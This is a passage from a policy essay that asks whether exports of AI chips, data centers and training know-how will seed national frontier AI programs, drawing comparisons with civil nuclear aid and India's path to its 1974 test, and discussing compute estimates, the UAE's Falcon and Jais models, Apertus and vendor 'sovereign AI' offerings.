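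From-scratch training is growing too. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. All of their models lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. Models behind the frontier can still be useful. For example, the Swiss canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the resulting model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models.

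CNAS gives two figures for the share of model projects that train from scratch. Its August update put the share at about 40 percent, but its count of 21 out of about 63 projects gives 33 percent. The figures probably differ because some projects both train new models and adapt existing ones. Using data to January 2026, Chavez counted 50 model projects, of which 17 trained from scratch, 19 used an existing base, 4 did both and 10 disclosed no method. The from-scratch share was therefore 34 percent without the mixed projects and 42 percent with them.

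The June figures fit the same pattern. If the 21 projects are all purely from scratch and there are four more mixed ones, the total is 25 of 63, or 40 percent. This is an inference, because the June figures don't list mixed projects separately. A third is the safer figure for projects known not to build on an existing model, and the true share may be higher because some developers don't disclose how they built their models.

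A more serious problem is that the index has no comparison group like Miller's countries without reactors. CNAS leaves out ordinary purchases of API access and any project without a stated national purpose, so a researcher who looked only at the index would find ambition in every country. A country that bought foreign AI services for years and never wanted anything more would be evidence against the seeding claim, but it would not appear in the index.

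Infrastructure projects can also be counted twice, because one like Abu Dhabi's cloud is both foreign assistance and a sovereign AI project. A comparison of the amount of assistance with the number of projects would show a strong correlation from this double counting alone. Projects that build models are a better outcome to study, and those that train models from scratch are better still.

CNAS also excludes the United States and China, whose companies have developed virtually all of the top-ranked models. This suits an index of countries trying to catch up, but it means the index includes no country that has reached the frontier. Miller had only fifteen program starts to study, and a study that counted only AI programs with compute on the leaders' scale might have none.

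### How far A.X K1 is from the frontier

A.X K1 shows how large the remaining gap is. Researchers measure training compute by counting arithmetic operations, and for a language model a common approximation is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

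The calculation counts only the parameters that the model uses for each token. K1 has 519 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many alternative blocks called experts. The model uses only 8 of 192 experts for each token, so about 33 billion parameters are active. Six times 33 billion times the 10 trillion tokens of K1's training data is about 2 × 10²⁴.

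SK Telecom's own plan, in its *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), provides a check on the estimate from parameters and tokens. The company expected to use 1,024 chips for 75 days, with each chip performing 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. That comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than the estimate but on the same scale.

In January 2025, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), from the US export-control agency BIS, announced controls on advanced chips and on the weights of certain closed models. The rule set the threshold for closed weights at 10²⁶ operations. The next administration abandoned the rule a few months later, but the number is still a common reference point in debates about regulation. K1 used about a fiftieth as many operations.

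The largest training run of 2026 with a published estimate appears to be OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations. In an undated summary, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about half that amount.

| Model or threshold | Training operations | Compared with A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|
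| Solar Open 2 | 0.9 × 10²⁴ | about half |
| A.X K2 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | four-fifths |
| A.X K1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | the same |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 10 times |
| US rule of January 2025 | 10²⁶ | 50 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 250 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 500 times |

The figures for the three Korean models cover only the main stage of training. The others are outside estimates. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which uses Epoch AI's data, even a "likely" estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If GPT-6 Astra used only a tenth of the published figure, it would still have used nearly 50 times as much compute as K1.

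The difference in hardware is just as large. According to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee 2025), the biggest data center of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At that rate, it could do K1's 73 days of computation in three or four hours.

K1 is also smaller than some other models from outside the United States and China. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train. Three came from outside those two countries: two from the French company Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco, the state oil company. Epoch AI rates all three estimates as imprecise, but each is at least five times its estimate for K1.

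Compute is a poor measure of quality, though. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead. K1 also falls below this lower threshold, but by a factor of five rather than fifty.

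The same pattern appears in the Korean models on a smaller scale. SK Telecom used less compute for A.X K2 than for K1, but K2 scored higher on every test, in some cases by more than 30 percentage points. Solar Open 2 used even less compute, and its developer reports that it roughly matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger Chinese model, on a test of Korean office work. Epoch AI has also warned that a single compute total can hide the effect of training a model to reason, because an operation used for that can improve the model far more than one used for ordinary training.

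A test of the seeding claim should therefore use what a program's models can do on a broad range of tasks to judge whether it aims at the frontier, and use compute to judge how serious the attempt is. A government that never commits more than a few percent of the leaders' compute is probably not trying to match them, even if it says so in its strategy papers. But the compute cutoff would need regular revision, because a fixed line of 10²⁶ operations would already have excluded some of the best models of 2026.

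### A bomb has a threshold and AI has a scale

Frontier AI has no recognized threshold like the one a government crosses when it makes a nuclear weapon. A government that makes a nuclear weapon violates the NPT if it has joined the treaty. It also needs a specific quantity of weapons-usable material, and a test explosion leaves little doubt that the weapon works. No treaty forbids a country to train an AI model of any size, and other governments could not conclude from any single experiment that the country had reached the frontier.

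The closest thing to a line in AI is a proposal for voluntary limits from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November 2026, he suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but also described drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from later training, such as the ability to write code. These limits are meant for companies already at the frontier and wouldn't stop a government from trying to reach it.

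In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the whole comparison is misleading. They give three reasons against controlling AI through something like the IAEA. First, AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, while the most important political use of fission is the bomb. Second, suppliers can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable input. Third, even an old and crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance.

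These objections also matter for the seeding claim, but they don't all count against it in the same way. AI's generality makes the claim less likely, because a country with thousands of chips can expand its use of AI in hospitals, banks and government offices without training a frontier model. A country with reactors has fewer ways to expand its use of nuclear technology without seeking a bomb, though most such countries were content with electricity.

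Assistance also matters less if suppliers can't withhold what a frontier program needs, because the recipient could have bought or copied the same things elsewhere. A seller's refusal would only have delayed the program. Horowitz and Kahn point to the large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and to open models that anyone can download. On this view, a country that trains frontier models after buying American chips would probably have trained them anyway.

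AI models are useful even well below the frontier, unlike a half-built bomb, and this could make a country either less or more likely to pursue a frontier program. A weaker model may be all the country needs, as Apertus seems to be for translation in Ticino, which leaves little reason to pay for a better one. But a government can also improve its models a little each year without ever making a decision as grave as building a bomb. Doing so breaks no promise and probably alarms nobody, so officials and companies who want a larger program meet less resistance at each step.

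The nuclear record is still relevant even though AI has no equivalent of the NPT, because the first fourteen years of Miller's data come before that treaty. If the comparison works at all, it should work best for those years. But Miller's data include few program starts, and splitting them between two periods leaves even fewer in each.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that suppliers can control an input to AI. Frontier training needs huge, expensive data centers that are hard to hide, and a steady supply of advanced chips. Many steps in making those chips depend on only one to three companies, while each dual-use nuclear good covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. By this measure, chip suppliers have more control over AI than nuclear suppliers have over the equipment for a bomb.

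If Belfield is right, the seeding claim is easier to defend and to test. A country that can't make advanced chips would need foreign help to start a frontier program, so the supplier's decision matters. Researchers could identify a serious program by its data center, whereas historians of nuclear weapons often have to guess when a government secretly decided to pursue them.

The figures on where chips go partly support him. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries. Compute is less concentrated among companies. Epoch AI estimated that the five frontier developers with the most compute together probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Suppliers also cannot track every chip. Stewart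 (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that trade data suggest smugglers moved about $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia.

Belfield said that major improvements in algorithms and better ways to spread training over many sites, among other things, would weaken his case. He expected the compute used in the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold between GPT-4 and 2030, and GPT-6 Astra, at nearly 50 times GPT-4's compute, is not far below that path. But McCandlish's disclosure means that a developer with better algorithms can reach the frontier with much less compute. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A commenter pointed out that McCandlish's statement covered most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may still have needed more than 10²⁶ operations.

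Better algorithms would also make ordinary chip purchases matter more. SK Telecom planned to train A.X K2 on 512 Nvidia Blackwell chips in about 70 days. At the same speed per chip, a cluster of 4,000, about the size of Abu Dhabi's cloud, would need roughly a year and a half to perform 10²⁶ operations, and frontier models would have advanced by then. The same cluster could perform 10²⁵ operations in about eight weeks. If 10²⁵ became enough to train a frontier model, many countries whose engineers knew how could attempt one with chips they had bought for something else.

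## Whether assistance transfers the skill to train frontier models

Chips bought for hospitals and ministries can train a large model only if someone knows how to train one. Some of that knowledge is written down, and anyone can send it abroad. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people gain only by doing the work, often beside someone who already has it.

In May 1964 the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked a few physicists who had never worked on weapons to design one from unclassified sources. Most of the results are still secret, but the public preface to the experiment's report shows that almost everything needed to design and construct a plutonium weapon was already in print. *Difficulties In Determining If Nuclear Training Of Foreigners Contributes To Weapons Proliferation* (1979), a report by GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, describes the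 experiment and also cites a warning from the government's arms control agency that even people with advanced training would find it very difficult and hazardous to build an actual device.

### What India received and what it built

India is the usual example of civil nuclear aid leading to a bomb. In *Oh Canada!*, Cirincione (2006) called Canada the bomb's "true mother", more than any Indian scientist. That is right about the plutonium but leaves out much of the work Indians did.

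The Indian program is older than Atoms for Peace. In 1944 Homi Bhabha, who founded the program, wrote to a charitable trust that India would have its own experts ready when atomic energy became economically viable. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who later led the team behind the 1974 test, recalled the letter in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Raja Ramanna, 1987*. In late 1954 Britain supplied drawings, technical data and enriched fuel for a small research reactor called Apsara. Indian engineers built the reactor, including its control and cooling systems, and started it up in August 1956. Ramanna remembered that they were racing to finish before a reactor under construction in Britain, and won by a month.

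In April 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with CIRUS, a 40-megawatt research reactor. Lance Noble describes the terms in Huntley and Sasikumar's *Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2006). Canada contributed $9.5 million in foreign aid to the $17 million project, and the United States provided 18.9 tonnes of heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. India promised to use the reactor and its plutonium only for peaceful purposes, but the promise was in a secret annex and Canada required no outside inspections. India also insisted that "peaceful purposes" could include explosions, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

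CIRUS started up in 1960 but was out of action at its formal opening, because bacteria that thrived in the warm local water had clogged the cooling system. Ramanna told WGBH that the Canadians had never met this problem at home, so their experience was little use and the staff at Trombay, the research center near Bombay, had to deal with something new. Indian technicians also worked to make their own fuel rods. Noble writes that they did so partly because Indian-made fuel would strengthen India's claim that it could use the plutonium as it liked.

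To extract the plutonium its reactor made, India needed a reprocessing plant and chemists who could handle intensely radioactive material. Some of that skill came from Britain. According to an official history by India's Department of Atomic Energy, Bhabha asked the British for help, and G.R. Hall, a professor from Imperial College London, came to Trombay to lead a team of radiochemists. Their laboratory then trained the chemists, engineers and metallurgists who worked with plutonium.

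The plant's design was American. In 1959 Bhabha bought plans from Vitro International, part of a company that had worked on the plutonium plants at Hanford, where the United States made material for its own bombs. American law allowed the sale, and nobody objected. Indian engineers adapted the plans and built the plant, which Bhabha then described as designed and built entirely by Indians. The government was still making much the same claim in Lok Sabha's *Technology for Reprocessing of Spent Fuel* (2007), an answer to the Indian parliament that credits the plant to "indigenously developed technology". According to *Reprocessing Spent N-Fuel*, an article on an anti-nuclear website, the plant had design faults, contamination and breakdowns, which suggests that its builders did not receive the know-how along with the drawings.

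Foreign help contributed least to the explosive device. In 1967 and 1968 Ramanna gathered physicists at Trombay, and one of them, Rajagopala Chidambaram, studied how the density of plutonium changes under heat and pressure, which a designer must know to make an implosion bomb. The team eventually had between fifty and seventy-five scientists, according to the online Nuclear Weapon Archive. They came from Trombay's staff, which already included more than a thousand scientists and engineers by 1959 (Nuclear Weapon Archive, 2001).

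Foreign governments and companies gave India the CIRUS reactor, its heavy water, a plant design and a start in plutonium chemistry, while Indians built the plant, made fuel and designed the device. Without CIRUS, they would have had to build a large reactor themselves. They probably could have, since they had built Apsara, but it would have taken years.

### Turnkey plants and blueprints

India bought power reactors too, and two of the deals offer a useful comparison for data centers. Under a 1963 agreement, General Electric sold India two reactors at Tarapur as a turnkey project, meaning the supplier hands over a finished plant. The United States was to supply the enriched fuel for thirty years. That same year, Canada sold India a power reactor and shared the blueprints.

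By 2006 India had completed 13 reactors based on the Canadian technology and was building five more, but it never copied the reactors at Tarapur. This is partly because the Canadian type runs on natural uranium, and India could not then enrich its own. A finished plant also gives its buyer much less practice in design and construction than blueprints do.

The skills did not carry over easily from one task to another, either. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but after Canada suspended cooperation, India took until 1981 to finish its second Canadian power reactor, which was already under construction. Missing equipment caused part of the delay, but Noble attributes it more generally to India's continuing dependence on Canadian help.

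### Who took the courses

Thousands of foreigners also trained in the United States. The best-known courses were at Argonne, near Chicago, and Oak Ridge, in Tennessee. Argonne ran a school from 1955 to 1960 and a more advanced institute until 1965. Students learned to design and run reactors. They could also study how to handle plutonium and reprocess fuel, and GAO judged that some of this could help a weapons program at least indirectly.

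GAO's enrollment figures give 784 places at the three schools. These seven countries took the most:

| Country | Argonne school | Argonne institute | Oak Ridge | Total | Pursued weapons, in Miller's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 30 | 75 | 16 | 121 | No |
| India | 15 | 50 | 8 | 73 | Yes |
| Italy | 35 | 9 | 11 | 55 | No |
| Spain | 34 | 4 | 4 | 42 | No |
| West Germany | 27 | 9 | 5 | 41 | No |
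| Brazil | 14 | 21 | 5 | 40 | Yes |
| Pakistan | 21 | 3 | 12 | 36 | Yes |

Indian students took almost a fifth of the places at the advanced institute, but Japanese students took more. Larger countries with serious plans for nuclear power sent more students, and most of the countries that sent the most never sought a bomb.

The courses passed on skill. Graduates later ran South Africa's uranium enrichment corporation and the atomic energy commissions of Pakistan and Egypt. But GAO concluded that nobody could accurately estimate how much training contributed to the spread of weapons, because nobody could know what the students or their governments intended. It also found that only 75 of the roughly 1,150 people in its survey of two American weapons laboratories came from nuclear engineering or other specifically nuclear fields, compared with 380 general physicists and 217 mechanical engineers.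 A government can therefore recruit many weapons designers from ordinary universities, although GAO thought nuclear training might matter more in a country that had never produced weapons material.

In Iran, equipment supplied by the United States remained after American training ended. Along with a research reactor, the United States supplied enriched fuel and hot cells, the shielded chambers in which technicians handle radioactive material by remote control. Fuhrmann points out that hot cells can be used to produce plutonium. In mid-1978, Oak Ridge began a two-year course for an initial group of 20 to 29 Iranians that covered reactor materials and the operation of hot cells, among other subjects. The course ended less than halfway through, in early 1979, when Iran stopped paying. Iran still had the reactor, and its secret reprocessing experiments followed a decade later. Its much larger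 enrichment program relied on centrifuge designs from the network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, which American reactor training would not have provided.

### Why help can fail

After India's nuclear test in 1974, and again after the discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991, many more people came to believe that Atoms for Peace had spread the capacity to make bombs. The political scientist Jacques Hymans observes in *Security Studies* that blaming Atoms for Peace is now commonplace (Hymans (2023)). Miller cites Hymans, Alexander Montgomery and Scott Kemp as critics of research that explains proliferation by the supply of technology.

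In his chapter "Stop Helping Me", Montgomery argues that assistance can slow a program down, because a team that lacks the skill to absorb a foreign design may waste years on it instead of learning on something simpler. Libya fits this well. It bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from Khan's network but still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its program in 2003.

Hymans sees management as the bottleneck. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* he argues that programs succeed when leaders let scientists work by professional standards, and stall when leaders interfere, hand out posts as favors and demand results by a certain date. In his view, foreign equipment doesn't fix bad management. He has also used Yugoslavia to argue that international exchanges can weaken a program by drawing its scientists abroad. Officials at the American laboratories gave some support for that when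 they told GAO that immigrants seeking US citizenship had done much of the research that might help a weapons program.

India's experience suggests that Hymans and Montgomery are right about when aid works. When asked about Bhabha's most important contribution, Ramanna said that Bhabha had changed how India administered science, by treating scientists as valued people and not as minor officials. An organization run that way could learn from Canadian operators and American drawings, but Libya would have gained less from the same drawings.

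Kemp doubts that aid is necessary at all. He studied the history of gas centrifuges and found that small teams with fairly ordinary workshops had built basic ones without foreign help. If he is right, a determined country can acquire the skill by itself, and refusing to export only delays it.

These objections weaken the second premise, that aid leads to weapons programs partly by building expertise, but they don't refute it. Aid did build expertise in India, which already had good scientists and a competent institution to employ them. It built much less where these were missing. A supplier asking whether its exports will create a rival should therefore consider the recipient's scientists and institutions as well as the goods being exported.

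### What people learn from running a data center

Local staff at a turnkey data center, like those at the Tarapur nuclear plant, learn to run it. They keep its power steady, cool it, connect thousands of chips and share them among users. Large-scale training depends on these skills. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours, in 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips. Operators have to find the faulty part quickly and restart from the last saved copy of the model. If the supplier runs the machines, as Oracle does in Abu Dhabi, local staff may not learn even these skills.

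Knowing how to keep a cluster running is not enough to train a frontier model on it. A developer first has to collect trillions of words, remove duplicates and low-quality text, and decide how much of the remainder should be code, mathematics or Arabic. These choices greatly affect the model, and a mistake may not show until weeks into training.

Trying every idea at full size would be too expensive, so developers experiment on small models. They train a series of them, each with several times more compute than the last, and plot how the error falls. If the curve is smooth, they extend it to predict how a much larger model will perform. Some changes that improve a small model have no effect or even do harm at a larger scale, and researchers learn to recognize these mostly from their own mistakes. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments rather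 than the final training of released models.

Post-training follows this main stage. The developer trains the model on good answers, then has it attempt many tasks and rewards the successful attempts. Someone must write tasks of the right difficulty and build graders that the model can't exploit. Throughout, a few senior people decide which of many plausible ideas are worth the compute. Their research judgment is tacit knowledge, which a country doesn't acquire by buying chips.

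Chips still matter to learning because people can't practice without them. India's staff got similar practice from the CIRUS reactor. It came with some training, but they learned the most by running it, repairing it and making its fuel. Researchers can learn from a cluster in the same way if its owner lets them use a large part of it for experiments that will often fail. A ministry that bought chips to run a tax chatbot has little reason to allow that.

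### Who trained the models of the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has had almost every kind of help. It had little AI research of its own in 2019, when Abu Dhabi founded the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). By 2023, institutions in the UAE were training some of the largest open-weight models in the world.

The Abu Dhabi government's Technology Innovation Institute made the best known of these, Falcon. Its largest version, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the formula of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly twice as many as SK Telecom used for A.X K1 about two years later. For a while Falcon led a public ranking of open models kept by Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. The institute trained Falcon on up to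 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon's cloud, not in a data center in the Emirates.

Much of the skill was hired from outside too. The paper on Falcon's training data has authors from both LightOn, a French AI company, and the institute. People who had already trained large models worked on Falcon with people who were still learning to, which is how tacit knowledge is usually passed on.

It can also leave the same way. Three of the French engineers, including Julien Launay, soon founded their own company, Adaptive ML. Hymans's worry about losing scientists would apply here, except that the institute could evidently still train models after some of its most experienced people had gone. In 2025 it released Falcon-H1, a family of models with up to 34 billion parameters that combines two ways of processing text. These models were smaller than its earlier ones, but the design was not a copy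 of Llama, and the institute reported that the largest version matched models about twice its size.

Jais, a model for Arabic and English, came from a closer partnership. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, built it in 2023 through its subsidiary Inception, together with MBZUAI and Cerebras, an American company that makes unusually large AI chips. Cerebras supplied the hardware, and its engineers co-wrote the paper that describes the model. G42 owned the supercomputer, but it was in California. Researchers in Abu Dhabi contributed knowledge of Arabic, which has far less text online than English, and the American engineers knew how to train models on Cerebras machines. Each side probably learned from the other.

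The third family is MBZUAI's K2, which is unrelated to the Korean A.X K2. The university's president, Eric Xing, came from Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and its institute for large models has offices in Silicon Valley and Paris as well as Abu Dhabi. Its researchers had trained a K2 model from scratch by 2024. K2-Think, the 2025 reasoning model, was instead built on one of Alibaba's Qwen models. At the end of that year the institute released K2-V2, a new 70-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. Its developers reported that it beat a similarly sized Qwen model from 2024 and came close to a larger one from spring 2025.

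By that comparison, K2-V2 was at least half a year behind the best Chinese open-weight models when it came out, and the leading closed models were further ahead. CNAS made no exception for the Emirates in its August 2026 conclusion about models trained from scratch, which suggests that the gap has not closed since.

The UAE therefore gained real training skill, mainly by hiring experienced people and building models with foreign companies. Chip exports can't explain how this began, because Falcon and Jais came well before the country's large chip agreements with the United States. Many of the researchers are foreigners, but that matters little for the seeding claim, since refugees from Europe did some of the most important work on the American atomic bomb. It matters more whether the government can keep these researchers, because foreign experts on good salaries have plenty of other offers.

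### Kazakhstan and Switzerland

Kazakhstan's AlemLLM had the most direct kind of help, since China's 01.AI supported its development. Its published description lists 247 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Switzerland's Apertus has, but its size is little evidence of what Kazakh engineers can do. If the reports that it was built on a proprietary Chinese base model are right, 01.AI had already made most of the difficult decisions before the Kazakh team became involved.

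What the team learned depends on how the work was divided, which neither the government nor the company has explained in much detail. Engineers who prepared the Kazakh text and tested the answers would have learned about data and evaluation, but not how to train such a model from scratch. A university group in Astana had earlier adapted Llama to Kazakh by itself, and it may well have learned more from that smaller project because it had to fix its own mistakes.

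By contrast, two Swiss federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, trained Apertus with the national supercomputing center and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as A.X K1. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia chips, so Switzerland depended on American hardware as much as South Korea did.

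Swiss universities already had strong machine learning researchers, and the supercomputing center had run large machines for decades. The Swiss could also read what others had published, so their skill in training models did not come from the imported hardware. The chips let them use that skill at a larger scale, much as CIRUS was more useful to India than it would have been to a country without Bhabha's scientists. Apertus still performs below the frontier, so the skill and the chips together were not enough to catch up.

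### Papers, weights and chips

Published methods have probably passed on more training skill than chips have. Between 1954 and 1968 the United States sent 87 nuclear libraries, each holding about 60,000 unclassified documents, to 62 countries and five international organizations. AI researchers have shared their methods almost as freely. A newcomer can download training code, cleaned collections of text and long technical reports, including the complete recipe for Apertus. Falcon, Jais, K2 and the Korean models all build on published designs. A team that has the papers can rent at least some chips, but without the papers it would have to rediscover the methods itself.

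Papers mostly describe what worked, though, and the leading American companies now publish little about how they train their best models. So a reader can more easily learn to build something like last year's open model than this year's closed one.

Fine-tuning an open-weight model teaches a narrower set of skills. Developers learn to prepare data, compare models and run the result, and they practice some post-training. They don't choose the design, filter trillions of tokens or plan a long training run, because the weights are the finished product and contain no record of the failed experiments. Most national model projects stop at fine-tuning, and CNAS found that three-fifths of the foreign models they build on are American. A group that needs more than its borrowed model can do has a reason to train its own, but a better free model comes out every few months, which can make the effort look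 pointless.

Access to the best closed models, which gives a country the least control, may come to matter more for skill than it used to. A model that can write and debug training code can do some of the work the Emirates hired engineers to do. Such access replaces expertise more than it transfers it, and it lasts only as long as the supplier continues to provide it.

The third premise, that AI assistance builds expertise as nuclear aid did, is thus true of some assistance but doubtful for most of what exporters sell. People who work on a real model with experienced colleagues learn how to train one. Papers and open weights help those who already have some ability, and chips give them something to practice on. Buyers of a turnkey data center mainly learn to run data centers, and most new sovereign AI projects are infrastructure.

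What a country does learn also goes out of date, because the frontier keeps moving. Falcon's engineers knew how to train one of the best open models of 2023, but a team with only that knowledge would be far behind in 2026. Even a generous one-time transfer would not be enough to reach the frontier, because the recipient would need to keep learning from the leaders or become good enough at research to do without them.

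## Whether vendors and customers form a lobby for a national program

Even if a country's engineers could train a frontier model, someone still has to ask for the funding. According to the argument from nuclear history, civil nuclear aid produced people and institutions that later lobbied for a bomb, and AI assistance will create similar pressure for a frontier program.

The idea owes much to the political scientist Scott Sagan. In the 1990s, most scholars and officials thought states sought nuclear weapons when they faced a serious military threat and could not counter it any other way. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, called this the security model and added two others. In the norms model, a bomb is a symbol that a state is modern. In the domestic politics model, it serves the interests of particular officials and agencies, whether or not it benefits the country.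 He thought each model explained some cases well and others badly.

In the domestic politics model, pressure for a bomb can come from the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the armed forces, and politicians whose supporters want one. Scientists in a state laboratory may like weapons work because it brings bigger budgets and is technically exciting. They also know far more than ministers about what a bomb would cost and how long it would take, so they can make one look cheap.

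### India's atomic scientists

In October 1964, eight days after China's first nuclear test, Homi Bhabha said on Indian radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost about $21 million. His figure came from American estimates for peaceful explosives and left out the reactors and plants that make the plutonium. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed building a bomb, but by the end of November he had agreed to let Bhabha's scientists study a "peaceful" explosion.

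Bhabha died in January 1966. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, thought a bomb was a poor use of money and tried to stop the work, but Raja Ramanna gathered his team of physicists at Trombay while Sarabhai was in charge. The establishment was divided, and its chairman could not fully control it. After Sarabhai died at the end of 1971, the new chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission favored a test, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the preparations in 1972. She made the final decision in 1974 with a few scientists and two senior aides, and the armed forces had almost no part in it. Ramanna later recalled that both aides had argued against going ahead.

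Historians disagree about how much the scientists mattered. Sagan sets out, and then challenges, the explanation that India had to respond to China's nuclear test because it had lost a war to China in 1962. But India took ten years to conduct its own test, then waited more than a decade to build an arsenal, a delay that fear of China does not easily explain. George Perkovich, in his history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, attributes much of the outcome to the scientists and the politicians they won over. The political scientist Sumit Ganguly puts more emphasis on China and on India's failure to get protection from another nuclear power. Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, makes a similar but general case against Sagan, arguing that domestic politics and norms matter but that security fears shape them.

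Others point to Gandhi's troubles at home, since the test took place ten days into a national railway strike. Those troubles may explain the date, but they explain the decision less well, because she made it in 1972, when she was still popular after India's victory over Pakistan.

India's nuclear scientists probably didn't make the decision to test alone, but the test probably wouldn't have happened without them. They had direct access to the prime minister, worked in secret and faced no rival experts. Foreign aid did not create this lobby, which had its own government commission by 1948, but plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor allowed it to offer a nuclear device. Nuclear establishments in most other countries with reactors seem to have asked only for more power stations.

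### What the vendors promise

Nvidia has done more than any other company to spread the phrase "sovereign AI". In November 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a conference in Paris that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI." He made similar remarks at a government summit in Dubai, and in February 2024 the company launched its sovereignty program.

*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that by June 2026 Nvidia had led or supported "AI factories" in 25 countries, from Ecuador to Vietnam. An AI factory is a turnkey data center that includes chips, networking and software, and some take as little as 90 days to install. Sovereign AI reportedly brings Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14 percent of its revenue, and forecasts put the figure at $200 billion in the coming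 years. Nvidia also needs these customers because the American cloud companies that buy most of its chips are designing their own.

Nvidia's local partner is usually a telecom company, which installs Nvidia's chips in its existing data centers. In Ecuador, the operator Telconet uses its AI factory for urban safety, among other things. Nvidia also supplies open-weight models, software for training models, and courses for local staff.

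This creates a constituency, but it may not specifically want a national program. A telecom company with an AI data center needs customers to use its capacity. A national model project would be a good customer, but so would a bank that runs an American or Chinese model.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell "sovereign clouds", which keep data in the customer's own country or region. In the simplest kind, the American company still owns and runs the machines, but software limits what it can see. Microsoft's customers, for example, can hold their encryption keys outside its cloud and withdraw access at any time. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues treat such promises as an admission that American law still applies to these clouds.

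In another kind of sovereign cloud, a local company runs the service. Orange and Capgemini, two large French companies, own Bleu, which operates Microsoft's cloud in France. Bleu earns its money from Microsoft's software, so a wholly French cloud would compete with it. A vendor that sells through companies like Bleu gains local allies with good reason to defend the arrangement.

In May 2025, OpenAI announced OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments a version of ChatGPT adapted to their country's language and needs, along with help building data centers. In return, OpenAI wants partner countries to invest in Stargate, its own data-center project, so a government that accepts spends some of its money strengthening the company it will depend on. The United Arab Emirates was the first partner.

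The vendors therefore have different interests in whether a customer country trains its own frontier model. If it does, OpenAI may lose a customer, but Nvidia gains a very large order. Nvidia's campaign is the most likely of these campaigns to encourage frontier programs, because Nvidia would profit whether or not the programs succeeded.

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the big vendors' offers often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. The same is true of most smaller companies that sell sovereign AI, because they build on foreign models, chips or clouds. The Stanford researchers mainly intend this as a warning to buyers, but it also bears on the seeding claim, because a ministry that believes it has already bought sovereignty has less reason to pay for its own program.

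### The comparison with oil

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares these sales with the concessions that gave American and British oil companies exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. Yew and colleagues worry mainly that companies that sell sovereignty also get to define it. In a 2024 slide for investors, Nvidia mapped its projects around the world and described nations "awakening" to the need to produce AI with their own infrastructure. Yew and colleagues print the slide beside a 1942 map by the oil company Esso. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyers of sovereign AI actually receive.

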